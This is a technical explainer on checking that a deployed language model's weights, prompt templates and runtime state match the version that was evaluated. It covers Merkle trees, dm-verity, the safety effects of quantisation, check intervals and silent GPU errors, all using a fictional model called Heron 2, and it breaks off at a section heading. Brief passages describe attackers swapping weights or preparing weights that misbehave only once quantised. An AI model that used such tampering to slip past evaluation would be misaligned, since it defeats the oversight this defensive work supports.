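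A common problem is that the server's local disk still holds last month's version, which a deployment script may reuse because the folder has the right name. The server should therefore compare the files on its own disk with the record, even if the registry has just passed its check. Operating systems keep recently written data in memory, so a check straight after the download may read that copy and pass even though the disk holds something else. Clearing that memory or restarting the server first forces the check to read from the disk.

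Many checks stop once the downloaded file has been verified. NVIDIA, for example, tells customers to verify a model's signature after downloading it. The file then stays on the disk, and the server may load it again weeks later after a restart. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encrypting deployed weights and limiting who can reach them, which makes a change in the meantime less likely. Its list of controls for weights does not include comparing them with the evaluated version. Ideally, the server would check the bytes as it loads them. An ordinary digest is awkward for this because the server has to read all 140 GB before it can tell whether any part is unchanged.

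### The Merkle tree

A Merkle tree lets a checker verify any small piece of a file against one short value. To build one for Heron 2, a program cuts the 140 GB into about 34.2 million blocks of 4,096 bytes and computes a 32-byte digest of each. It then joins the digests in pairs and computes a digest of each pair, leaving about 17.1 million. It repeats this step until only one digest, called the root, remains. This takes 26 rounds in total, because 34.2 million lies between 2²⁵ and 2²⁶.

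If one bit of the weights changes, the digest of its block changes, and so does every digest above it, up all 26 levels to the root. An attacker can't avoid this without breaking SHA-256.

A checker can verify one block without the rest of the file. It computes the block's digest, combines it with the digest of the neighbouring block, combines the result with the neighbouring digest one level up, and continues to the top. If the final value equals the recorded root, the block is unchanged. For Heron 2 this takes 26 neighbouring digests, or 832 bytes. The checker can get them from an untrusted source, because a false digest would produce the wrong root.

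An auditor can also use the tree to check a random sample of blocks. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, give the standard formula for the chance of catching a change. If m of N blocks have changed and the auditor checks k of them at random, the chance of hitting at least one changed block is

P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k) ≥ 1 − e^(−km/N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A new version of Heron 2 would differ in nearly every block, so a handful of blocks would be enough to expose it. If somebody had altered only 100 blocks, a 95% chance of finding one would take about a million checks, or 4.2 GB of reading. For a single altered block, the auditor would have to read 95% of the file. Sampling is therefore a cheap way to find a wrong version but a poor way to find a small edit or a flipped bit.

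### Checking each block as the server reads it

Linux includes a tool called dm-verity that uses a Merkle tree in this way. When a program reads data from the disk, dm-verity computes the digest of each block and follows the tree up to the root. The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* explains that the read fails if the values do not match. The program then receives an error instead of the altered data.

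The tree in dm-verity is much flatter than the binary one above. A 4 KB block holds 128 digests of 32 bytes, so each digest in the tree covers 128 below it. Heron 2 would therefore need four levels instead of 26, and the tree would take up about 1.1 GB, or 0.8% of the size of the weights.

Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models on protected hardware, built its Modelwrap system on dm-verity. Modelwrap prepares and loads a model as follows:

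1. It downloads one exact version of the model from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models, and checks the files against the site's checksums.
2. It packs the weights and configuration into a read-only disk image, in a standard layout so that anyone who repeats the process gets the same image.
3. It builds a Merkle tree over the image and publishes the root.
4. When the server starts, it receives the root as part of its start-up instructions. The hardware includes those instructions in its attestation, a signed statement about what it loaded.
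5. As the serving software reads the weights, dm-verity checks every block against that root.

This detects changes made between checking a file and using it. Tinfoil considers an attacker who controls the software underneath the server and changes the disk after somebody has verified a signature. With a one-time check, the server would load the altered weights, whereas Modelwrap makes the read fail. The serving software needs no modification because the weights appear to it as an ordinary disk.

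The checks mainly slow start-up. In Tinfoil's own measurements, preparing the 183 GB model GPT-OSS-120B took about four minutes, and loading a model from a fast disk took about 80% longer with the checks than without. Once the weights are in the memory of the graphics processors, dm-verity no longer checks them, so it doesn't slow the model's answers, but it also doesn't protect the weights from anything that happens to them after that point.

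An auditor still has to connect Modelwrap's root with the evaluation. The root covers a whole disk image, so it won't equal any of the digests in Northgate's record. For a public model, the auditor can build the image from the evaluated files and compare the roots. Users of a private model can confirm that the root stays the same from one day to the next, but not that anyone tested that version. For them to confirm that, Northgate would have to build the image itself during the evaluation and add the root to its record.

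### When the digests should differ

Engineers often change model files on purpose before deployment. They may convert the weights to another file format, or split them across several machines when one is too small to hold them. An auditor should then expect the files not to match the record, even though the weights may be unchanged. In such cases, instead of comparing files, the auditor can compare the tensors, which are the named arrays of numbers that make up the weights.

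Patodiya (2026) used this method in *Broken on Arrival*, comparing the type, shape and bytes of each tensor and ignoring the surrounding metadata. An earlier version of the check hashed the tensors in file order and wrongly reported that every rebuilt file was different. If a tensor is split across several machines, the checker first has to join the slices in the right order. An evaluator who expects a conversion can make this easier by recording a digest for each tensor as well as each file.

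Quantisation is harder to deal with because it changes the weights themselves, storing them at lower precision to save memory and time. In a typical 4-bit format, a small group of weights shares a scale, and each weight becomes a whole number that the software multiplies by that scale. With a scale of 0.02, the weights 0.113 and 0.118 both become 6, and the software reads both back as 0.12. Heron 2 would shrink from 140 GB to a little over 35 GB. But nobody could recover the original weights from the smaller file, and comparing digests would not show whether the rounding did any harm.

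Recent experiments show that it sometimes does. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in its original 16-bit format and three quantised ones. One of these, AWQ, uses sample text to work out which weights need the most protection. Each figure in the table comes from 300 prompts, with another AI model judging the answers.

| Format | Instructions followed | Deceptive requests fulfilled | Harmful requests fulfilled |
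|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (BF16) | 83.3% | 42.7% | 14.7% |
| 8-bit (INT8) | 80.3% | 47.0% | 13.3% |
| 4-bit (AWQ) | 77.7% | 45.3% | 11.0% |
| 4-bit (INT4) | 82.3% | 53.7% | 19.0% |

The INT4 version followed instructions almost as well as the original but complied with 11 percentage points more of the deceptive requests. It also fulfilled more harmful requests, but the increase was only 13 answers out of 300, which could be chance. The version made with AWQ, another 4-bit method, fulfilled fewer harmful requests than the original.

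Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found much larger effects across 51 combinations of model and precision. In nine of them, the usual measures of answer quality held steady or improved while the share of harmful requests that the model refused fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The worst case was a one-billion-parameter Llama model quantised with GPTQ, a 4-bit method. With milder quantisation, to 8, 6 or 5 bits in GGUF (a file format popular for running models on personal computers), refusal rates changed by less than three points. None of the models had more than about seven billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to the largest models.

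The quantisation method and sample text also affect how the model behaves. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests a method that fine-tunes a model on ten examples while quantising it. Attacks on the resulting 4-bit Llama-2 model succeeded 18.5% of the time when the examples were harmless and 77.4% of the time when they were harmful. A record of a quantised model should therefore include the data used to quantise it.

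Other results are more reassuring. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025), language experts judged 90.6% of the original Llama-3.1-8B's answers safe, against 90.8% for a 4-bit version made with a method called QUIK and 78.8% for a 2-bit version made with another method. But an AI judge rated QUIK the safest of three 4-bit methods for Llama and the least safe for Mistral-7B. Approving a quantised model because the same method worked well on a different one would therefore be unwise.

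### Connecting a converted file to the evaluation

The most direct remedy is to evaluate the converted file and record its digests. Later comparisons are then exact again, and the results apply to the version that people use. The new evaluation should include the safety tests, since Kadadekar's results show that good quality scores can't replace them. It should also cover every language the service offers. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that quantisation generally weakened safety on prompts in languages other than English, notably Korean. If the developer has trained the model to forget dangerous information, the evaluator should test again whether the model can produce it. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites a finding that up to 83% of such information can return after quantisation.

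A short retest can easily miss a difference. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. In 145 of them, both versions had exactly the same score, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. What matters for the size of the test is the share of questions on which only one version is right, d. To show that two versions differ by less than a margin m, with an 80% chance of success if they are in fact equally accurate, an evaluator needs about

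n = (2.49 × √d / m)²

questions. For the median disagreement in Singh's collection, 12%, and a margin of two points, this comes to 1,855. Heron 2 got only 48 of its 1,200 medical questions wrong. If the quantised version also got 48 wrong, and none of them were the same, d would be 8% and the test would need 1,237 questions, slightly more than Northgate has. The 300 dangerous requests would be too few unless the two versions disagreed on five or fewer.

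Even a thorough retest doesn't prove that the converted file came from the original, which matters to anyone relying on the earlier evaluation for whatever the retest left out. A second remedy, repeating the conversion, can show where the file came from. The auditor runs the same program with the same settings on the evaluated weights and compares the result with the deployed file. If they match exactly, the person who made the file can't have slipped in a change during the conversion.

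Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face to find out how often this is possible, and none recorded everything an auditor would need. Nineteen gave the version of the conversion program, but none fully described how the publisher had compiled it. Compilation matters because a compiler can combine a multiplication and an addition into one step that rounds once instead of twice. The tiny difference occasionally leads the program to choose another scale for a group of weights, which changes the bytes in the file.

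Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight converted files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. They reproduced one using only the published information, and seven when they also copied the exact precision of each tensor from the deployed file and turned off the compiler shortcut. Turning off the shortcut had no measurable effect on quality in the model they tested. They could not reproduce one input, the importance matrix, which is a set of statistics from sample text that some conversions use to identify the weights that matter most. When they recalculated a matrix from the same text, they got slightly different numbers, which changed 141 of the 335 tensors in the converted file. The auditor therefore needs the original matrix, and the record should contain its digest.

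An exact match is not evidence that the converted model works. Patodiya tested 305 files from the official library of Ollama, a program for running models locally, and found seven that failed almost every programming task. Rebuilding five of them from the original weights gave the same tensors, so those five were not corrupted and the conversion recipe was at least partly at fault. For one model, adding an importance matrix raised the score at three precision levels from zero to between 76 and 113 tasks out of 164. An attacker can also prepare weights that behave well at full precision but badly once quantised, and repeating the conversion would reproduce the bad behaviour.

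The remaining remedy is a signed chain, in which whoever converts the model signs a statement giving the digests of the input and output files. *Atlas* (2025) proposes a system in which each such statement includes the digests of the statements about its inputs, so that an auditor can trace a deployed model back through every conversion to its training data. Sharif's *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (2026), the draft internet standard, would cover quantisation, among other steps. Liu and Tsai point out that a signature on the converted file alone is not enough, because it shows who made the file but not what they made it from.

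Checking a chain takes much less work than repeating the conversion, but the auditor has to trust the signer. A dishonest converter could alter the weights and sign a false statement about where they came from. If the statement also lists the recipe, the importance matrix and the software details, somebody could repeat the conversion and expose the lie. Neither a chain nor an exact rebuild shows how the converted model behaves, so for a model whose safety results matter, there is no good substitute for testing the converted file. It is usually simplest to convert the model before the main evaluation, so that the evaluator tests the files the servers will load.

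### Checks that pass when they should fail

A comparison can report a match for a damaged file if the digest was taken after the damage. AWS explains that S3 can create a file's checksum at upload and keep it for as long as the file exists. If a bad memory module corrupted the file before upload, the damaged version will still match that checksum. NVIDIA signs its models just before publication, so its signatures can't reveal an error introduced between testing and signing. Detecting such an error requires a digest taken during the evaluation itself.

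A check can also miss a change when the record is stored next to the file. Many model folders contain a text file of digests, and anyone who can replace the weights can usually replace that list too. A signature prevents this only if the checker requires a particular signer. A Merkle tree can be stored safely beside the data as long as its root comes from somewhere else. The Linux kernel documentation warns that the root must be trustworthy because nothing above it in the tree verifies it.

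A system may also report a digest it calculated earlier instead of reading the file again. S3's stored checksum for a file is the value from the upload, whereas the newer job computes one from the bytes now in storage. An auditor can sometimes detect an old digest from the response time. A disk that reads 2 GB per second needs 70 seconds to read 140 GB, so a digest returned within one second can't come from a new read. An auditor with a copy of the weights can also send the operator a random number and ask for the digest of that number followed by the file. The operator can't have calculated that digest in advance.

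Some dm-verity settings create the same risk. One makes it check each block only the first time a program reads it, so it can miss later tampering. Another logs corrupt blocks but still passes them to the program. Even with the strict settings, a status of "valid" means only that every check so far has succeeded, so a server that has read just a tenth of the weights can report it.

Finally, an old checkpoint (a saved version of a model) can pass because it matches its own signed record. An auditor should start from the evaluation report that people are relying on now, take the digests from that report's record and look for them on the server, rather than start from the folder and look for a record that fits. The auditor must also look up each of the server's files in the record, because checking only the recorded files will miss an extra one, such as a second prompt template that the serving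 software uses instead of the recorded one.

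## Deciding how often to compare

A comparison shows whether the files matched the record when the checker read them. If a server's copy changes an hour later, nobody will know until the next comparison. More frequent comparisons shorten that delay but use more disk and processor time.

*A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, by Baker, Shah and colleagues, derives a formula for how the interval between checks affects the risk of losing data. The formula covers two copies of the same data, each of which can be used to repair the other.

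### How long two copies last

Baker and colleagues distinguish two kinds of fault. The operator notices a visible fault, such as the failure of a whole disk, at once. A latent fault, such as a misdirected write, stays hidden until somebody reads the data and checks them. The formula uses five averages:

- MV is the mean time until a visible fault, and MRV is the mean time to repair one.
- ML is the mean time until a latent fault, and MRL is the mean time to repair one after its discovery.
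- MDL is the mean detection delay for a latent fault.

Baker and colleagues assume that faults occur at random and that a disk's age makes no difference. If M is the mean time until a fault, the chance of one within a time t is

1 − e^(−t/M)

which is close to t/M when t is much shorter than M. With a mean of 32 years, for example, the chance of a fault in any one month is about 1 in 384.

The operator loses data if the second copy goes bad before the first is repaired. After a visible fault, the danger lasts for the repair time, MRV. After a latent fault it lasts for MDL + MRL, because the repair can't start until a check has found the damage. If the two copies fail independently, the mean time to data loss (MTTDL) is given by

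1/MTTDL = (1/MV + 1/ML) × (MRV/MV + (MDL + MRL)/ML)

The second bracket is the share of the time during which one copy is damaged, and the first is the rate at which faults hit the other copy. When latent faults are much more common than visible ones, the terms containing MV hardly matter, and the formula shortens to

MTTDL ≈ α × ML² / (MRL + MDL)

The correlation factor α accounts for faults with a shared cause, such as a power failure that damages both copies. It equals 1 if the copies fail independently. A value of 0.1 means that once one copy has a fault, the other tends to have one ten times sooner than if they failed independently.

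The interval between scrubs enters the formula through MDL. If scrubs are T days apart and a fault occurs u days after one of them, it goes undetected for T − u days, until the next scrub. The fault is equally likely to occur at any time in the interval, so the average delay is T/2. This holds only if every scrub finds every fault, which Baker and colleagues call unrealistic. If each scrub finds a fault with probability p, the average delay rises to T × (1/p − 1/2). Scrubs that miss half of all faults therefore triple the average delay, from half an interval to one and a half.

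### The effect of three scrubs a year

Baker and colleagues apply the formula to a 146 GB Seagate disk. They assume a repair time of 20 minutes and an ML of 280,000 hours, which makes latent faults five times as common as visible ones.

Without scrubbing, a latent fault remains until the other copy also fails. The paper therefore treats the first latent fault as certain to end in data loss, so the mean time to loss is 280,000 hours, or 32 years. With three scrubs a year, the interval between scrubs is 2,920 hours, and the mean time to detect a latent fault (MDL) is half that, or 1,460 hours. Repair adds 20 minutes. Dividing 280,000² by 1,460⅓ gives a mean time to loss of about 53.7 million hours, or 6,129 years.

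| Two copies of the data | Mean time to data loss | Chance of loss within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| No scrubbing | 32 years | 79% |
| Three scrubs a year, independent faults | 6,129 years | 0.8% |
| Three scrubs a year, α = 0.1 | 613 years | 7.8% |

Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the detection delay. Cutting the repair time from 20 minutes to zero would add less than two years to the 6,129-year figure, whereas scrubbing six times a year would double it.

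Absolute figures for the mean time to data loss are not forecasts, partly because real disks wear out and their latent errors come in bursts. In *Mean time to meaningless*, Greenan, Plank and Wylie accept the measure for quick comparisons between systems but call its absolute values "essentially meaningless". *Keeping Bits Safe* uses ten imaginary storage systems to illustrate another problem. Three lose data in their first year, four after 2.4 million years and three after 4.8 million. The mean is 2.4 million years, yet someone buying one of these systems would have a 30% chance of losing data within a year.

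The 6,129-year figure is only approximate, even on its own assumptions. The full formula, which includes visible faults, gives about 5,100 years. Baker and colleagues also use one copy's fault rate for the first fault, although either copy can fail first. The standard formula that Greenan and colleagues quote would halve the result. On the other hand, two faults on a pair of disks may damage different files, and then each disk can still repair the other. The effect of changing the interval is more dependable, since halving it roughly doubles the expected time to loss as long as detection takes much longer than repair.

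### From lost data to unevaluated answers

If a server's copy of an AI model goes bad, the operator can usually fetch the evaluated files again. The harm comes from the answers that users receive in the meantime from a model nobody has evaluated. A simple measure of this exposure is

exposure = requests per day × share of traffic affected × detection delay in days

Suppose Heron 2 runs on 200 servers, each with its own copy of the model, and together they answer 10 million requests a day. If one copy changes, it gives 50,000 answers a day. With weekly checks, the average delay before detection is 3.5 days, so users receive about 175,000 answers from the changed copy in that time. Daily checks reduce this to 25,000. If a faulty release changed every copy at once and the operator checked them all at the same time once a week, users would receive an average of 35 million answers from changed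 copies before detection.

| Time between checks | Average delay | Answers if one copy changes | Answers if all copies change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 91 days | 4.6 million | 910 million |
| One month | 15 days | 760,000 | 152 million |
| One week | 3.5 days | 175,000 | 35 million |
| One day | 12 hours | 25,000 | 5 million |
| One hour | 30 minutes | 1,000 | 210,000 |

These are averages. The worst case is twice as high, and it is the number to plan for because a failed check seldom shows when the change happened. If a weekly check fails on one server, the operator has to treat all 350,000 answers since the last successful check as suspect.

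The exposure continues until somebody takes the server out of service. If that takes two days, the changed copy produces 125,000 answers with daily checks instead of 25,000, and still produces about 101,000 with hourly checks. An operator in that position would gain more from responding faster than from checking more often.

Adding a copy to an archive makes it less likely that all the copies will be lost, but adding one to a service creates another copy that can go wrong. If each copy changes once in ten years on average, a service with 200 copies will have a change about every 18 days.

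The measure counts answers without accounting for how much harm they do. A flipped bit in one weight may leave nearly every answer as good as before, but an edited prompt template could remove a safety warning from all of them. The operator can allow for this by checking the prompt template and configuration every few minutes, since these files are so small that reading them takes almost no time.

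### Scheduled and triggered checks

An operator can also run a check at events such as a new release, a restart or the loading of the weights into memory. If the server has to pass the check before it receives any requests, a release with a bad file that would have produced 35 million answers under weekly checks produces none, though the server starts more slowly.

Triggered checks are particularly important for servers that run only briefly. Many services start extra servers at busy times and shut them down a few hours later. A server that runs for six hours has only a one-in-four chance of being up during a daily check, but it always has to load the model, so a check triggered by loading will cover it.

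Some faults occur without any event to trigger a check:

- A server misses an update and keeps running the old version. Nothing has happened on that server, so nothing prompts a check.
- An engineer edits a prompt template by hand, and the serving software picks up the new text without restarting.
- A spare copy that no server loads decays on a disk in another region.
- A deployment script skips its check because of a bug, and the server starts normally.

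In the first case, the check also has to use the current record, since the old version would match its own.

A scheduled check of the files can't find a fault that arises in memory after loading, because the files on disk are still correct. *SILK* (2026) describes a design for language models that instead checks the weights continuously as the processor uses them.

Security rules already combine the two kinds of check. myctrl.tools' *SI-7(1) Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity* reproduces a control from NIST's catalogue that covers integrity checks at startup, at security-relevant events and at a chosen frequency. The events include installing new hardware or software and discovering a new threat. According to Open Security Architecture, the control lets an organisation select one or more of these options. FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government use,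 requires checks at security-relevant events and at least monthly. On a monthly schedule, a single changed copy of Heron 2 would give about 760,000 answers before a check caught it, so an operator could meet the rule and still have a large exposure.

### Checking only some of the copies

To save effort, an auditor might check a random sample of servers. The sampling formula given earlier for blocks of a file works for copies too. If 20 of the 200 copies have changed and the auditor checks 10 at random, the chance of finding at least one changed copy is

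1 − C(180, 10) / C(200, 10) ≈ 66%

Checking 27 copies would raise the chance of finding a changed one to 95%. If only one copy has changed, checking 10 gives a 5% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance would require checking 190. Spot checks are therefore useful for catching a bad release that reached many servers, but they will rarely catch a fault on one machine.

Repeating the spot check helps, but how the auditor chooses the servers makes a large difference. Altman and Landau (2019), in *Selecting efficient and reliable preservation strategies*, simulated archives with several copies of each document. They warn against drawing a fresh random sample each time, because some items then go unchecked. If Heron 2's auditor draws 10 servers at random every week, each server has a 36% chance of going unchecked for the first 20 weeks, and finding a single changed copy takes 19.5 weeks on average.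 If the auditor instead works through the list 10 servers at a time, the same effort covers every server in 20 weeks and finds the changed copy after 10 weeks on average.

Altman and Landau also found that spreading an annual audit over four quarterly segments, with a visit to every storage service in each, greatly improved a collection's chances of survival. An operator of AI models can similarly spread the checks of its 200 servers evenly over the week, one about every 50 minutes, instead of doing them all on Sunday night. The total amount of reading stays the same, and a fault on a single server still takes 3.5 days to find on average. But if every copy has changed, the next check will fail, after an average of 25 minutes, and users will have received about 175,000 answers instead of 35 million. After one failure, the operator has to check all the other servers immediately, since the remaining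 scheduled checks would take the rest of the week.

The auditor can also check a small part of every copy. Altman and Landau recommend frequently requesting a few documents from each storage service, which is enough to show whether the service still exists. Similarly, reading a few random blocks on each server every hour would quickly expose a wrong version of Heron 2. The auditor could then read each copy in full once a week to look for smaller changes.

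### What the reading costs

Reading all of Heron 2's weights takes 70 seconds. If the processor can compute the digest as fast as the disk delivers the data, a daily check would keep the disk busy 0.08% of the time, and an hourly check about 2%. To avoid slowing other work, the operator could limit the read speed to 100 MB per second, and each check would then take 23 minutes.

Each server should compute its own digest and send only the result. If a central computer fetched all 200 copies instead, it would move 28 terabytes, filling a 10-gigabit network link for more than six hours. For larger collections, *Keeping Bits Safe* estimates that computing checksums for a petabyte in a month requires the equivalent of three gigabit connections running constantly at full speed.

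Checks that give way to other work can become too slow to be useful. *Integrity Checking and Monitoring of Files on the CASTOR Disk Servers* (Lien, 2011) describes a program at CERN that checked very few files a day because it had to avoid disturbing normal reading and writing. Lien rewrote it to detect when a disk was busy, which made it much faster, and CERN installed the new version on more than 15,000 servers. An operator should therefore record how long each full round takes, since the detection delay depends on that time and not on the scheduled time.

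Research on supercomputers offers a way to balance the effort of checking against the harm of finding a change late. Long calculations save their state at intervals so that they can resume after an error. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) shows that the best interval is about √(2Cμ), where C is the time needed to save and μ is the mean time between errors. At that interval, the time spent saving roughly equals the time errors are expected to waste. If errors occur every 8.76 hours on average and a save takes ten minutes, the interval is about 100 minutes.

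The same reasoning works for integrity checks. If a round of checks costs K, changes occur every μ days on average and each day of an undetected change does harm worth H, the total cost per day is K/T + HT/(2μ). It is lowest when

T = √(2Kμ/H)

Suppose each of Heron 2's servers costs $20 an hour and can do nothing else while it reads its files. A round of 200 checks then costs about $78. If a change occurs every 18 days and does $50 of harm each day it goes undetected, the best interval between rounds is about 7.5 days. If the harm is $5,000 a day, the best interval falls to 18 hours.

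These prices are invented, and few operators will know how often their models change. The square root makes the result less sensitive to mistakes, so a guess for μ that is four times too high only doubles the interval. Putting a price on a day of unevaluated medical advice is harder than estimating μ. Since reading the files costs so little, checking at least daily is probably sensible unless the harm is clearly small.

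### What archives do

Libraries and archives have long discussed how often to check fixity, the property of a file that has not changed. The Digital Preservation Coalition suggests, as a general guideline, checking tapes once a year and hard drives every six months. APTrust's *3.3.5 Information integrity measurements* gives a 180-day interval for two of the repository's storage classes. In *Checking Your Digital Content*, De Stefano, Fleischhauer and colleagues (2014) recommend checking files whenever they arrive or move, and then regularly, perhaps monthly, quarterly or yearly.

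More recent guidance gives less weight to a fixed frequency. *A Risk Driven Approach to Bitstream Preservation* (Wheatley, 2022; updated by the Digital Preservation Coalition in January 2025) bases the frequency on each organisation's assessment of its risks. In *Fixity checking*, the University of Melbourne also asks staff to consider the cost and environmental impact of checks. NDSA (2026), an alliance of preservation organisations, analysed 89 survey responses. It found that 94% of respondents used fixity information, that the frequency of their checks varied widely, and that a quarter had never encountered an error.

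Some archives now check less than they used to. Wheatley reports that the University of Illinois first ran full, independent checks on its files in cloud storage, then moved to checking new files and a random sample of the rest. Wheatley thinks archives don't need to repeat all of a cloud provider's checks, but adds that archivists have not agreed on how far to trust providers. An AI operator can't safely draw the same conclusion, because a provider's checks won't detect that somebody has uploaded the wrong version of a model.

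The archives' intervals are also too long for a model in daily use. An archive can often wait six months between checks because few people read any given file and other good copies exist. In six months, a single changed copy of Heron 2 would give 4.6 million answers. A six-month interval does suit the copies of the evaluated model that Northgate, Heron 2's imaginary evaluator, keeps in storage. Nobody uses those copies from day to day, but the operator may need one to repair a server. Northgate's main risk is therefore the one in Baker and colleagues' formula, that both copies are damaged before anyone checks them.

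## Checking the model that is actually running

File checks cover only what is stored on disk, but users get answers from a program running in memory. A server with perfect copies of Heron 2's files can still give wrong answers if its memory or processors are faulty or its software has a bug. A request may also go to a different server that nobody has compared with the record.

### Faults in memory

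Once a server has loaded Heron 2, the weights may stay in the memory of its two graphics processors (GPUs) for weeks. Radiation or a worn memory cell can flip a bit in that time. Data-centre machines guard against this with error-correcting (ECC) memory. A common design stores eight check bits with every 64 bits of data. Each check bit records whether a group of bits contains an odd or an even number of ones, and the groups overlap so that each bit belongs to a different combination of them. If one bit flips, the combination of groups that no longer match their check bits shows which one it was, and the memory flips it back. If two bits flip, the memory reports an error it can't repair. Three or more flips can go undetected.

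ECC protects data only while they are in memory. If a processor computes a wrong number, the memory will store it and ECC won't detect the error. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 GPUs at ByteDance that had silently corrupted data, and ruled out the ECC-protected memory as the source. But ECC can also miss errors in memory. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), also studying ByteDance's machines in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, found a GPU whose memory changed one bit of a stored number without triggering ECC.

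An operator can look for such changes by rereading the weights in memory, much as a scrub rereads a disk. An H100 GPU reads its memory at up to about 3 terabytes per second, so a simple checksum of its 70 GB half of Heron 2 should take well under a second. The result won't match any digest in Northgate's record, because serving software usually rearranges the weights as it loads them. The operator therefore has to record a baseline checksum straight after loading, and should do so on several servers to check that they agree.

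### What one flipped bit does

Heron 2 stores each weight in the bfloat16 format, which has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the power of two that sets the number's size) and seven for the fraction (its finer digits). The closest bfloat16 value to 0.01 is 0.01001, whose bits are 0 01111000 0100100. The effect of flipping a bit depends on which of the 16 bits it is.

| Flipped bit | New value | Effect |
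|---|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.01007 | 0.6% larger |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.01392 | 39% larger |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.02002 | doubled |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 5.4 × 10⁻²² | practically zero |
| Highest exponent bit | 3.4 × 10³⁶ | multiplied by 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| Sign bit | −0.01001 | sign reversed |

The model adds up thousands of products at each step, so a 0.6% change in one of its 70 billion weights will rarely alter a single word. But a weight of 3.4 × 10³⁶ is far larger than everything else in the sum. If the model multiplies it by anything above about 100, the result exceeds the largest number bfloat16 can hold and becomes infinite, and the model's answers can become nonsense. Nearly all the weights in a language model are smaller than 2, so their highest exponent bit is 0. Flipping that bit makes such a weight enormous, and about one random flip in 16 will hit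 that bit.

Bit flips with subtle effects are more worrying for an auditor than those that produce nonsense, because nonsense gets noticed. The subtle ones may make some answers slightly worse until the server is restarted, which loads a fresh copy of the weights and removes the error.

Faulty processors tend to produce a different mix of errors. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations of permanent faults in the circuits of a data-centre GPU. About half of the wrong values were zeros, and only 1% were infinite or "not a number", the code for an undefined result. Among the rest, the high exponent bits flipped least often. Software that checks only for infinite or "not a number" values would therefore have missed 99% of the wrong values.

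### Processors that miscalculate

Mitra and colleagues estimate that about one in a thousand chips in Google's data centres silently miscalculates, and the problem affects every type of computing chip. Meta (2025) also reports about one silent fault per thousand devices. Heron 2's 200 servers contain 400 GPUs, so at that rate there is a one-in-three chance that at least one miscalculates.

A typical defective chip gives correct outputs nearly all the time. Mitra and colleagues put checks into thousands of training jobs. Among the AI accelerators found to be defective, the median produced 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 45 days. Some are much worse. Zheng and colleagues replayed the jobs that had exposed their 23 defective GPUs. The worst GPU got the job wrong every time, and the best got it wrong about once in 100 million runs.

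Most measurements of hardware errors come from training, where one wrong number can spread to thousands of machines and spoil weeks of work. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the model's training system immediately repeated any step with suspicious results and compared checksums from each device. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed a real hardware fault, or about one corrupted step in 6,700.

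Lei and colleagues monitored ByteDance's training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours and found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three caused a visible failure. Heron 2 runs for 3.5 million GPU-hours a year, so at the same rate it would have about two incidents a year. Incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the monitoring period to five in the second as ByteDance removed the faulty GPUs. But the system checked only a sample of some calculations, so it may have missed incidents.

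Part of the method is a checksum for matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of a language model's computing time. Suppose a GPU multiplies two small tables of numbers:

A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (5 6; 7 8), A × B = (19 22; 43 50)

The rows of the result add up to 41 and 93. The GPU can also get these totals without the full multiplication by adding up each row of B, which gives 11 and 15, and multiplying A by those two numbers: 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If a fault had turned the 50 into 51, the second row would add up to 94 and the totals would not match. For large tables the extra work is tiny, because the check multiplies by one column instead of thousands.

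Ordinary rounding also makes the totals differ slightly, so a mismatch isn't proof of a fault. The system therefore saves the inputs of a suspicious calculation, repeats it when the GPU is idle and compares the two results bit for bit. In production this slowed training by 0.86%.

Testing chips before use is not enough. Lei and colleagues report that the manufacturer's diagnostic tests found only two of the faults on eight machines that had already corrupted data. Zheng and colleagues found that tests before deployment caught only a quarter of ByteDance's cases, while 40% appeared after about a year of use. They suspect that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits.

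It is harder to say how often such faults spoil a user's answer. Meta warns that one faulty device used for inference (running a trained model to get answers) can give wrong results to thousands of people and bypass privacy rules, but it publishes no rate. Training involves much the same calculations, because the model first computes an output, as it does when answering a user, and then works backwards to adjust its weights. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn for silent corruption. Nine of them made errors while computing outputs. In one type of calculation, the worst machine got 2.9% of the numbers wrong, and another got fewer than one in ten billion wrong.

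A training error can remain in the weights permanently, but an error during inference affects only one answer unless it damages something that stays in memory. For a service like Heron 2, a single miscalculation is therefore probably a small risk, and a badly defective GPU left in service for months is a larger one.

To find such a GPU, the operator can run a fixed set of prompts on every server and compare the numbers inside the model with those saved from a healthy server. The cloud provider in Ma and colleagues' study runs a similar test, using a short training run for which it already has the correct results. An exact comparison works only if the software always performs its additions in the same order. Many serving programs don't, because they process several users' requests together and the grouping keeps changing. The operator also has to repeat the test. Lei and colleagues ran one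 job 50 times on a GPU they knew was faulty, and only one run went wrong.

### Three serving faults at Anthropic

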